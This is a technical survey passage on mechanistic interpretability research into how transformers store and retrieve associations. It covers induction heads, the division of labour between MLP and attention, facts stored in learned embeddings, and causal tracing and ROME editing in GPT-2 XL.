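In the bigram task, $W_F$, the linear layer that stands in for the MLP, has the simplest input for learning the global bigrams, because the current character's embedding reaches it directly through the residual stream and the same bigram probabilities apply to every string. When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices of their simplified model together, the model's predictions for ordinary characters improved quickly, while the induction head took longer to develop. The head's output matrix $W_O^2$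 also learned many of its pairs early, but this helped predictions only a little because the key-query matrices had not yet learned where to attend.

A second experiment isolated the induction head. The researchers removed $W_F$ and trained the model only to predict the token after a trigger, starting from each trigger's second appearance. They froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps and measured what the others learned. The output matrix learned the right pairs even when both key-query matrices stayed at their random initial values, but the key-query matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The second layer's key-query matrix, $W_K^2$, was easier to learn with the first layer's $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ was with $W_K^2$ frozen, although training them together seemed to help both.

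By the averaging argument, the output matrix can be learned before the key-query matrices. While the key-query matrices are still random, attention is nearly uniform, so the head returns roughly an average of all the characters so far. Suppose b follows the trigger a in a given string. When a appears again, b must already be in the context, whereas other characters need not be more common than usual. Across many strings, the average therefore contains slightly more of b when the answer is b, and gradient steps store that difference in the output matrix.

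Once the output matrix can turn a retrieved b into a prediction of b, attending more to b's position reduces the loss, so $W_K^2$ can begin to learn. Before that, shifting attention between positions does not move the prediction in a useful direction. $W_K^1$ is learned last because copying the previous character helps only if the second layer uses the copy. Bietti and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, one gradient step on each matrix in this order is enough to form the induction head.

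The data affect the speed of each stage. The in-context rule took longer to learn when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers changed from string to string. The researchers suggest that fewer or rarer triggers slow learning in the output matrix because the data then contain fewer trigger successors to learn from. Changing the triggers between strings mainly slows learning in the key-query matrices, since $W_K^2$ has to store more characters. Models trained on successors drawn uniformly from all characters could later retrieve both likely and unlikely ones, but models trained on successors that were already likely under the bigram probabilities did worse on unlikely ones.

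### When the two predictions compete

Late in training, the induction head and $W_F$ compete, since both add to the scores of the next character. Wang and Sato calculate how the two contributions combine in a constructed model with sharp attention. If the current token is $q$, the score of a candidate $v$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(v\,|\,q) + \tau\, f_v$$

where $f_v$ is the share of earlier occurrences of $q$ that $v$ followed, and $\tau$ is the strength of the output matrix. In the earlier example, the bigram probabilities give n a lead of about 3 over b as the successor of a. If b followed a every time in this context, $\tau$ must exceed 3 for b to win. If b followed it three times out of four and n once, $\tau$ must exceed 6.

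Wang and Sato tested this with a two-layer model trained on pairs of capitals and countries. They gave it prompts in which a capital appeared several times with each of two unfamiliar partners. The model chose a partner more often as that partner's share of the occurrences grew, as the formula predicts. It also relied on its training knowledge more often when the two partners were equally frequent, which is also consistent with the formula because each partner then gets only half of $\tau$. But it also relied on that knowledge more often when one partner had almost all the occurrences, even though the formula gives the context its greatest advantage in that case.

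### Learning the relation before the subject

Frequency also affects the order of learning within attention. Nichani and colleagues study their factual recall task, in which the prompt contains a subject and a relation among noise tokens. They prove that training a model with one attention head, no softmax and no MLP eventually brings the loss to zero. If there are many more subjects than relations, and enough different noise tokens, the model first goes through a stage where its prediction depends only on the relation. Given a prompt about the capital of France, the model at this stage assigns each capital a probability that matches how common that capital is as an answer, so it usually names the wrong city.

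The reason is the same as in the example of France and Peru. If $S$ subjects and $R$ relations are all equally common, each relation appears in one of every $R$ prompts and each subject in only one of every $S$. The weights for relations therefore grow while those for subjects are still close to zero.

In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started at about 3.5, the logarithm of the total number of answers (32). It levelled off at about 2.1, the logarithm of the number of answers that fit the relation (8), and then fell to zero. Sixteen subjects are far fewer than the theorem requires for this many relations and answers, so the plateau also occurs outside the extreme case that the proof covers. A model with softmax attention and random embeddings had a similar plateau.

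Nichani and colleagues call this stage hallucination because the model's answers are plausible but wrong. The comparison with errors in large language models is suggestive at most. The small model stops giving such answers with further training, and nobody has shown that a large model's wrong answers come from facts at this stage of learning.

### Frequent words in the MLP

A model without an MLP has to store everything in attention. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies what happens when both sublayers are available, and distinguishes two kinds of prediction. A distributional association depends only on the last token, as when "the" follows "to". In-context reasoning, in the paper's deliberately simple sense, depends on several tokens that may be far apart. After "John gave a book to", the distributional association gives "the", while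 in-context reasoning may give "Mary" if that name appeared earlier.

Their task adds noise to the bigram task. Each string pairs one trigger with a correct successor drawn at random from 65 characters. After each occurrence of the trigger, the correct successor appears with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise a generic token appears, which is the same in every string. They train with $\alpha = 0.5$. Every string ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. The generic token corresponds to "the", and the correct successor to "Mary".

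A two-layer transformer with ReLU MLPs learned to predict the generic token within the first few training steps and the correct successor only later. After training, it gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, which matches the data. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the correct successor to about 0.98. That MLP had therefore supplied almost all of the prediction of the generic token.

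The second layer's attention head put little attention on generic tokens, even though they followed about half of the triggers in the context. In a model pretrained on strings without noise, the head at first attended to whatever followed a trigger, but further training on noisy strings narrowed its attention to the correct successors there also.

### Gradient noise

To explain why the MLP learns the generic token first, Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer side by side. All trainable weights start at zero. They calculate how far one gradient step on $m$ strings raises the score of the generic token above those of the $N$ ordinary tokens. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the results for strings of length $T$ are:

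| | Signal | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward layer | $\eta_f\,\alpha$ | $\eta_f\,/\sqrt m$ |
| attention | $\eta_v\,\alpha/N$ | $\eta_v\big(\sqrt{(1/(TN)+1/N^2)/m}+1/m\big)$ |

The learning rates are $\eta_f$ for the feed-forward matrix and $\eta_v$ for attention's value matrix. With $N = 65$, $T = 256$, $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 strings and $\eta_f = \eta_v = 1$, the feed-forward layer has a signal of 0.5 and an error of about 0.1. Attention has a signal of 0.008 and an error of about 0.012, so chance differences between strings can hide what it should learn. These figures are only a rough illustration because the theorem does not specify the constants.

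The two sublayers store different things because they receive different inputs. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger's embedding at full strength in every training example. Attention starts out uniform, so the value matrix receives an average over the whole string, in which each token has a weight of about $1/N$. The averages from two strings have an inner product of roughly $1/N$, whereas the trigger's embedding has an inner product of 1 with itself. The first training step also leaves the key-query matrix unchanged, because the value matrix is still zero and where the head attends has no effect on its output.

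Once the feed-forward layer predicts the generic token, predicting it with attention too adds little. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the next training step on the key-query matrix favours positions just after the trigger and, among these, correct successors over generic tokens. The proven advantages are tiny, of order $1/N^3$ and $1/N^4$, but the trained models developed the same preferences.

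Attention can store the generic token when a model has no feed-forward layers. In such a model, the value matrix learned to predict both the generic token and the correct successor, and kept the two largely separate. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of outer products in order of strength, and the weakest nonzero term held the association with the generic token. Removing that term left clean predictions of the correct successor, provided training was not too noisy. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this result for two ordinary tokens and $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4.

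### Truncating MLPs in pretrained models

The same decomposition makes it possible to test larger models. A method called LASER, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces a weight matrix with the sum of its strongest outer products and discards the rest. Chen and colleagues applied it to MLP weights in Pythia-1B, an open language model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the most probable next words changed as follows:

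| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

They also used 100 sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", with random names. 14,000 steps into training, the right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the" in the full model and 12.3 times as probable after truncation. Pythia learned in a similar order to the small model, predicting "the" from about the tenth step and beginning to prefer the right name only after about 2,000.

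However, "the" is a valid prediction. The full model continued the first prompt with "the north of Spain", which is grammatical and names the right country, though Madrid is in the centre. The full model also predicted "Spain" when given a slightly longer prompt ending in "the country of". The experiment shows that the discarded parts of the MLP favoured common words, but not that the full model lacked the answer or failed to use it.

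The result also doesn't mean that facts are stored outside the MLP. Chen and colleagues count "Madrid is located in Spain" as reasoning because the model has to combine a subject with a relation. Truncation keeps the strongest parts of each matrix, which may well include Madrid's association with Spain. Their distinction is therefore between predictions from the last token and predictions from several tokens, not between knowledge and reasoning.

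Truncation had mixed effects on GSM8K, a harder task consisting of mathematical word problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after truncation, with one to eight worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
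| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

Truncation helped all three models with one or two examples in the prompt and hurt all three with four or eight. Only the gain for Phi-3 with one example was large. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may remove spurious associations. It probably also removes some components the models need, because removing only spurious associations should not lower accuracy when the prompt contains more examples.

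### Training with one sublayer frozen

We can also find out what each sublayer contributes by stopping it from learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style transformers with some weights frozen at their random starting values. One version freezes the MLPs. Another freezes the query and key matrices but still trains the value matrices. A third, called MixiT, replaces the attention weights with fixed random numbers, so each position receives the same mixture of positions whatever the text contains.

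| Task | Standard | Frozen MLPs | Frozen queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrieving a value from the context | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| repeated retrieval | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| bits stored per trained parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

In the first task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys. MixiT scores about the same as picking one of the listed values at random. Repeated retrieval means applying the induction rule more than once. In "adcada", for example, the final a leads back to d, and d leads back to c. Models with frozen MLPs did both tasks almost perfectly, so neither task needs a trained MLP, but both need attention weights that depend on the text.

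More surprisingly, the models with frozen queries and keys could also retrieve. They formed induction heads even though their key-query matrices could not learn any pairs. Attention weights also depend on the residual stream, and the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs can learn to write vectors to it that the random matrices happen to match. An induction head can therefore store its list of triggers in $W_K^2$, as Bietti and colleagues found, but the information can also be stored elsewhere. However, as the list of pairs grew longer, accuracy fell faster in the frozen models than in the standard model.

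In the memorisation task, the models had to learn 262,144 random pairs, each with one of 512 values. Freezing the MLPs hurt memorisation the most. It halved the number of trainable parameters, but each remaining one stored only 1.13 bits, compared with 2.98 in the standard model, so having fewer parameters does not explain the whole loss. The standard model's capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per parameter, because it had learned every pair and might have had room for more. Freezing the queries and keys removed just 8 per cent of the trainable parameters, yet accuracy fell to 69 per cent. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorising and that trained attention helps them.

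Three other tasks hardly needed trained attention. MixiT matched or beat the standard model at adding ten-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance and judging whether a review was positive. It did clearly worse at language modelling, with a log perplexity of 3.73 on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.78 for the standard model and 3.07 for the model with frozen queries and keys. On educational web pages, freezing the queries and keys raised log perplexity by only 0.11, from 3.05 to 3.16.

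These experiments show what the remaining parts can learn when one part cannot. As with the all-attention network, they do not show where a fully trainable model would have stored the same information. The model with frozen MLPs stored a fifth of the random pairs in its other weights, but an ordinary transformer might store hardly any of them there.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already stores associations, so it may only need to change how the model retrieves them. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) studies prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The answer, Poland, is not in the prompt. The model has to use stored facts about Einstein and Newton to infer that the relation is nationality, and then use that relation to retrieve a fact about Curie.

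Their model has one attention head followed by an MLP that stores facts as triplets of subject, relation and answer. Given any two members of a triplet, the MLP returns the third. The researchers freeze the MLP and train only the attention weights for each position. The model outputs the relation first and then the answer. Training rewards both outputs, and without the reward for the relation, this model could not get more than a third of the answers right.

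The hard part is telling the right relation from one that swaps the two answers, linking Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. To score a relation, the MLP adds the attention on the subject and answer in each pair, squares each total, and sums the squares. If all four tokens get attention of 0.25, both relations score $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If Einstein and Germany get 0.4 each and Newton and England get 0.1 each, the right relation scores $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the swapped one still scores 0.5.

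Huang and colleagues prove that, in the smallest version of the task, training finds this kind of solution, with equal attention within each example and unequal attention between the two. Training first reaches a point where all four tokens get equal attention and the gradient is zero. A small random disturbance then makes the attention unequal. Fine-tuning doesn't need to cover every fact. The number of training prompts only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects, and in experiments eight prompts were often enough for high accuracy. The pattern also appeared when the MLP had learned its facts in an earlier training phase instead of having them built in.

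A small amount of fine-tuning can teach attention to use facts that the MLP already holds. But the researchers froze the MLP during fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether training would otherwise have changed what it stores.

### How far training separates the sublayers

Chen and colleagues' noisy recall task is the clearest case of training producing a division of labour that was not needed. Without an MLP, attention stored the link between the trigger and the generic token. When both sublayers were available, the MLP learned the link first, and attention specialised in the correct successors. However, the explanation that the MLP learns first depends on the training set-up. By their theorem, attention can also learn the generic token reliably in one step from about $N$ strings if its learning rate is about $N$ times larger. The proof that the MLP learns faster at first covers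 only the first step from zero weights, with a linear layer in place of the MLP.

The head start also depends on the association needing only the current token. Most facts need a subject from earlier in the text, which reaches the MLP only after attention has learned to move it there. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* cites earlier work in which attention circuits formed before the MLPs began to store facts, the reverse of the order for bigrams. The gradient argument for bigrams can't simply be extended to facts, though the two findings don't conflict.

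For facts, the separation seems to be weaker. Garcia and colleagues used two criteria to measure how many facts a transformer could learn with a fact-storing MLP inside it. The stricter criterion, from *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, tests whether the transformer takes its answers from that MLP. The looser one requires only 99 per cent accuracy on the training facts. With the same number of parameters, the transformers stored roughly two to eight times as many facts by the looser criterion as by the stricter one. Garcia and colleagues infer that the attention layer was helping to store facts, even though the model already had an MLP built to do so.

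## Facts stored in embeddings, with the MLP as selector

The capacity results of Nichani and colleagues assume embeddings fixed at random values, so the model has to store facts in its attention matrices or its MLP. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the embeddings are trained too, as they ordinarily are, a model can store a subject's attributes in the subject's own embedding. The MLP then doesn't have to store any facts and instead acts as a relation-conditioned selector, which picks out the attribute for the relation being queried.

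### One subject and two relations

In the task, the model receives a subject and then a relation, and must output the correct attribute. There are $N$ subjects, $R$ relations, and $N$ attributes shared by all relations. Each relation randomly pairs every subject with a different attribute.

The construction gives each attribute a code, a list of $6\log_2 N$ entries, each $1$ or $-1$. Codes of this length can differ enough for argmax decoding to tell them apart. With 4,096 attributes, each code has an inner product of 72 with itself and at most 54 with any other. A subject's embedding consists of the codes of all its attributes, one after another, followed by a zero. A relation's embedding is zero everywhere except in the last entry, which holds the relation's number.

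Suppose "capital" is relation 1 and "currency" is relation 2, and shorten the codes to three entries. If Paris has the code $(1,1,-1)$ and the euro has $(-1,1,1)$, the embeddings are

$$\text{France} = (1,1,-1,\;-1,1,1,\;0), \qquad \text{currency} = (0,0,0,\;0,0,0,\;2)$$

The attention head gives both tokens equal weight, and its value matrix doubles the average, so the MLP receives the sum $(1,1,-1,\,-1,1,1,\,2)$. The MLP then computes a penalty $c$ for each block, equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the last entry. The penalty is 2 for the first block and 0 for the second. Each entry $z$ of a block becomes

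$$[z-c]_+ - [-z-c]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ is ReLU. With $c=0$ this expression equals $z$. With $c \ge 2$ both terms are zero, because $z$ is only $1$ or $-1$. The first block therefore becomes $(0,0,0)$, the second stays $(-1,1,1)$, and their sum is the code for the euro. For a question about the capital, the last entry would be 1 and the result would be the code for Paris.

The MLP's weights contain nothing specific to France, Paris or the euro. If France changed its currency, only the second block of its embedding would have to change.

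The embedding needs $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions, so doubling the number of subjects adds only six dimensions per relation. The number of hidden units also grows in proportion to $R\log N$. (This MLP has one more hidden layer than usual, which it uses to compute the penalties.)

Even the selector is unnecessary if no two questions have the same answer. France and "capital" can then each have their own short code, and the embedding of Paris can be the two codes side by side. Adding the embeddings of France and "capital" gives the embedding of Paris. This needs only $6\log_2(NR)$ dimensions, and the facts are stored in the embeddings of the answers.

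### Selection by attention alone

Attention can also select the fact. Ravfogel and colleagues construct a layer without an MLP that has one head per relation. At the relation token, the head for "currency" attends to the subject if the relation is "currency", and otherwise to the relation token. The head's value matrix copies only the currency block. The relation token has zeros in that block, so the head writes nothing when it attends to that token.

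A deeper version needs only two heads per layer but $1+\log_2 R$ layers, where $R$ is the number of relations. The first layer copies all the subject's attributes to the relation token. Each later layer reads one binary digit of the relation's number and erases the attributes whose relations have a different digit. With 16 relations, five layers with two heads each replace one layer with 16 heads.

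The output-value matrices in these heads only select among blocks, and would be the same for any set of facts. In Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction, by contrast, the output-value matrices store the possible answers for each subject and relation.

### Learned and frozen embeddings

To see whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, for a maximum of 65,536 facts. The MLPs had the usual single hidden layer, four times as wide as the embedding. The attention weights were uniform, but learned attention gave similar results.

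Models with learned embeddings memorised every fact once the embedding had 128 dimensions, even with 16 relations. When the researchers froze the input embeddings of subjects and attributes at random values as a control, the models needed 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations. The construction would need 1,153 dimensions here.

They then fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and looked for the smallest embedding dimension $d$ that gave 95 per cent accuracy. With learned embeddings, this dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theorem suggests. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had 64 hidden units, and roughly in proportion to the square root of that number when the MLP's width was $4d$. We would expect this if the MLP stored the facts, because its parameter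 count is proportional to $d$ in the first case and to $d^2$ in the second.

The control does not exactly match the setting Nichani and colleagues analysed, because its output embeddings were still trained. With 512 dimensions, the output embedding table has about 2.1 million entries, as many as the MLP. Some of what the frozen models learned may therefore be stored in this table, outside the attention and MLP sublayers.

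### Evidence for a selector

High accuracy doesn't show how a model stores its facts, so the researchers ran three further tests. In the first, they fitted a linear map for each relation to predict the attribute's vector from the subject's embedding, then tested it on subjects left out of the fit. Because the facts are random, other subjects' facts don't help predict the answer, so the map can succeed only if the subject's embedding contains the attribute. With learned embeddings, accuracy was almost perfect in all models large enough to memorise the facts. With frozen embeddings, which can't learn the facts, it was at chance.

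This test shows where the information is, but not whether the MLP uses it. In the second test, the researchers used the fitted maps to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that would replace one attribute with another, such as the euro with the yen. They measured how often the model gave the new answer for that relation and how often its answers for the other relations stayed the same. Models with enough capacity scored highly on a combination of both measures. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several versions of each change and reported the best.

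In the third test, they replaced all the facts. They froze the trained model, drew new random pairings and used the fitted maps to calculate subject embeddings that encode the new attributes. Without further training, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. A model whose MLP stored the old facts could not have done this. In the models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave accuracy near chance.

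The third test is the strongest evidence that the MLP is a selector, because it removes every learned fact but keeps the mechanism. Accuracy is "substantial" but not perfect. The shortfall could come from the linear maps, which only approximate the information the MLP uses, or from something in the MLP that suits the original facts.

### What small models get wrong

Models too small to memorise everything make mistakes, and the two accounts predict different kinds. If all of a subject's attributes share one vector, the most likely mistake is failing to suppress the wrong ones, such as answering "euro" when asked for the capital of France. Ravfogel and colleagues call this a gating failure. They also counted answers that were right for a similar subject, and answers whose embeddings were close to that of the right attribute. With 16 relations and learned embeddings of 24 to 48 dimensions,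 these three kinds made up 84 to 89 per cent of errors, and nearly all of these were gating failures.

The comparison with frozen embeddings is more informative when the models are about equally accurate:

| Embeddings | Dimension | Accuracy | Gating failures, as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

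If wrong answers were random, only 0.37 per cent would be gating failures, so models with frozen embeddings also confuse a subject's attributes far more often than chance. An MLP that stores facts should make some of these errors, because the keys for France's capital and France's currency both contain France's embedding and therefore overlap. The much higher rate with learned embeddings, at similar accuracy, distinguishes the accounts.

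The probabilities support the same conclusion. Models with 48 dimensions assigned an average of 36 per cent of the probability to the right attribute and 34 per cent to the subject's other attributes. When they were wrong, the right attribute typically ranked third out of 4,096.

### Questions with several steps

Storing attributes with the subject becomes expensive for questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" If a model has to answer at once, the embedding of x must contain an answer for every possible chain of relations. Alternatively, the MLP can store single facts and look up one per layer. A third option is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out each intermediate answer as a token. That token has an embedding with its own attributes, so every step is a question about a single fact. For chains of $k$ relations, the constructions need the following, leaving out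 constants and logarithms:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| single facts in the MLP | $k$ | $k$ | $NR$ |
| all final answers in the embedding | $k$ | $R^k$ | $R^k$ |
| chain-of-thought | 1 | $R+k$ | $R$ |

With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the MLP that stores facts has a width of about 65,000 for any number of steps. The selector MLP needs a width of only 256 for two steps but about 65,000 for four, and each subject's embedding must be as long as the selector is wide.

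In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models with learned embeddings and chain-of-thought were almost perfect on chains of up to four relations. Without chain-of-thought, accuracy fell sharply with longer chains and more relations. With frozen embeddings, models failed in nearly all cases, even with chain-of-thought.

### When embeddings reflect structure that no fact states

A model may be able to take a shortcut through a chain of facts if the facts are structured, but not if they are random. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* studies a graph of many separate paths leading out from one central node. A model memorises which nodes are neighbours and, for three-quarters of the paths, learns to name the first node when given the last. It is then tested on the other paths. A model that only looked up neighbours would have to work back along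 the path one node at a time, which should be very hard to learn without training on the intermediate steps. Yet transformers reached up to 100 per cent accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps.

The first and last nodes of a path never appeared together as neighbours, but their embeddings were more similar than those of nodes from different paths. The model can therefore find the first node in one step, by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose embedding is most similar to the last node's.

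The paper contrasts two ways to score whether $v$ is a neighbour of $u$, where $\Phi$ stands for the embedding:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

In the associative version, the embeddings are arbitrary and the matrix $W$ stores which nodes are neighbours. In the geometric version, the embeddings themselves store this information, and their inner products also reflect how close two nodes are when they are several steps apart.

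It isn't clear why training prefers the geometric version. The similarity between nodes of the same path appeared even when models learned only which nodes were neighbours, so the longer questions did not cause it. Limited capacity did not cause it either, because on small graphs the same models could memorise all the neighbours with frozen embeddings. The associative version was also faster to learn, taking two training steps on a small graph where the geometric version took about 100. For sparse graphs, the associative version needs at most twice as many bits as the geometric one.

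The speed result complicates the idea that the first matrix to learn an association leaves little error for the others to correct. Here, training found the associative solution first and still reorganised the embeddings afterwards. A simpler model with only an embedding layer partly explains this. Its training favours the directions that describe the graph's large-scale shape (the top eigenvectors of a matrix built from the list of neighbours), even without a limit on dimension. But that model can't form an ordinary associative memory, so it can't show why a transformer ends up with the geometric version instead.

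The two papers use "geometric" in different ways. Ravfogel and colleagues' embeddings contain the attributes supplied in training, and their facts have no larger pattern to discover, whereas the graph embeddings contain relations that appear in no training example. In both cases, the learned embeddings store information that the fixed-embedding analyses place in other weights. The graph results come from small and medium-sized models trained on artificial data, and the paper leaves open whether they extend to natural language.

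### Probes of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar structure in five pretrained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used the language model Claude to compile facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the output embedding of the answer's first token from the subject's vector. They tested the probe on new subjects and ranked its prediction against the whole vocabulary.

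The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, averaged 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films at the best layer. The input embeddings already contained some of the information, scoring 0.44 for people, but scores rose through the middle layers and usually peaked in the second half of the network.

The researchers repeated the analysis for three of the models on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to facts from the Wikidata database. They kept only facts that the model knew. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right token first in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, while always giving the most common answer would be right in 14 to 18 per cent. Accuracy was 85 or 86 per cent for the languages a person speaks, but 42 per cent or lower for genre and place of birth.

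This evidence is correlational. A linear map can extract the answer from the subject's vector, but the model may not extract it that way, and the researchers did not repeat the swap or replacement tests on these models. Success on new subjects is also weaker evidence here than it was with random facts, because a person's name is a clue to their country and language, so a probe may partly infer the answer from the name. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer doesn't rule this out.

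A small one-layer transformer trained on sentences from the compiled facts was closer to the theory. It learned 99.4 per cent of the facts. Probes on its input embeddings ranked the right token first 71 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for probes after the layer. When each subject and attribute was a single token, even if its name had several words, accuracy rose above 97 per cent.

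### A third place to store facts

Storing facts in embeddings takes many more parameters than the $\log N$ growth of the embedding dimension suggests, because the embedding table has a row for every subject. The table has about $N \times 6R\log_2 N$ entries. By the earlier capacity results, an MLP that stores the $NR$ facts needs about $NR$ parameters, so neither the table nor the MLP is clearly smaller once constants and logarithms are counted. Any design needs enough capacity for the roughly 692,000 bits that specify the facts in the 16-relation experiment.

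The storage has therefore moved to the embeddings without shrinking, and the sizes of the trained models support this. At 128 dimensions, the MLP and the attention layer's value and output matrices have about 164,000 parameters, so each parameter would have to hold more than four bits to store all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work that found a rate of about two bits per parameter. The input embeddings have another 524,000 parameters, which is ample room for the facts.

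The model with learned embeddings used fewer trained parameters overall, roughly 1.2 million compared with 4.7 million for the frozen model at 512 dimensions. But the experiments covered only a few dimensions, and the MLP and the embedding were widened together. A model with low-dimensional frozen embeddings and a very wide MLP might have needed far fewer than 4.7 million, so the comparison does not show that storing facts in embeddings takes fewer parameters.

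Storing the facts in the embeddings still matters for the claim that both sublayers are memories. In Ravfogel and colleagues' one-layer model, attention brings the subject's attributes to the relation token and the MLP selects one, so neither sublayer needs to hold a fact. The MLP still has the key-value form, but its keys and values would describe how to select an attribute rather than facts about France. The fixed-embedding theorems still describe what the sublayers can store, but they don't establish what the sublayers will store when the embeddings are also trained.

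The embedding table is itself an associative memory, and it is unusual in having no crosstalk between rows, because each token's key is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The associative account therefore still holds, with the embedding table as a third store alongside the attention and MLP layers.

It is less clear how much a large language model can use that store, because its embedding table has rows for tokens, and many names, such as Marie Curie, take several tokens and have no single row. Attention has to combine the parts of the name, and some weights have to supply the attributes associated with the full name. This may be why the probes did better in later layers than on the input embeddings. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that information reaches the prediction first from the relation's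 positions and then from the subject's. This order fits either account, since early MLPs could store the facts and add them to the subject's vector, while later layers only select from it. Finding an attribute in that vector with a probe doesn't show which weights put it there.

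## Where pretrained language models keep facts

A large language model could store facts in its attention matrices, MLPs or trained embeddings. Measuring how many facts it stores doesn't show where they are. Garcia and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), among others, for the finding that trained models store facts at the optimal rate, as the best hand-built memories do. But that rate applies to whole models, and the capacity theorems allow either attention or MLP layers to reach it. To locate facts, researchers have to change a model's activations or weights and observe the effect on its answers.

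### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicted "Seattle", and they recorded all its activations. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the same noise but restored the activations of one part of the network to their values from the first run. They measured that part's effect as the rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third.

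Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention had more effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

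To block the path through the MLPs, the researchers next restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding attention outputs at their noisy values did not produce this contrast. The answer therefore depends on what the middle MLPs compute from the subject. Meng and colleagues hypothesise that these MLPs recall the subject's properties, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

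Tracing follows activations, so an MLP output it identifies as important may not be a stored fact. The output could be a clearer version of the subject's name that later layers use to look up the fact.

### Writing a new fact into an MLP

Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether MLP weights can hold facts. ROME treats the MLP's second matrix, $V^\top$, as a linear associative memory. The key is the full vector of hidden-unit activations, $k = \sigma(Wx)$, so a fact is stored under a pattern across many units. This differs from the key-value reading of MLPs, which gives each unit its own key.

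Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of the name and averages the activations at its last token, which gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for an MLP output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it adds one outer product to the matrix:

$$V^\top \leftarrow V^\top + \frac{(v_* - V^\top k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

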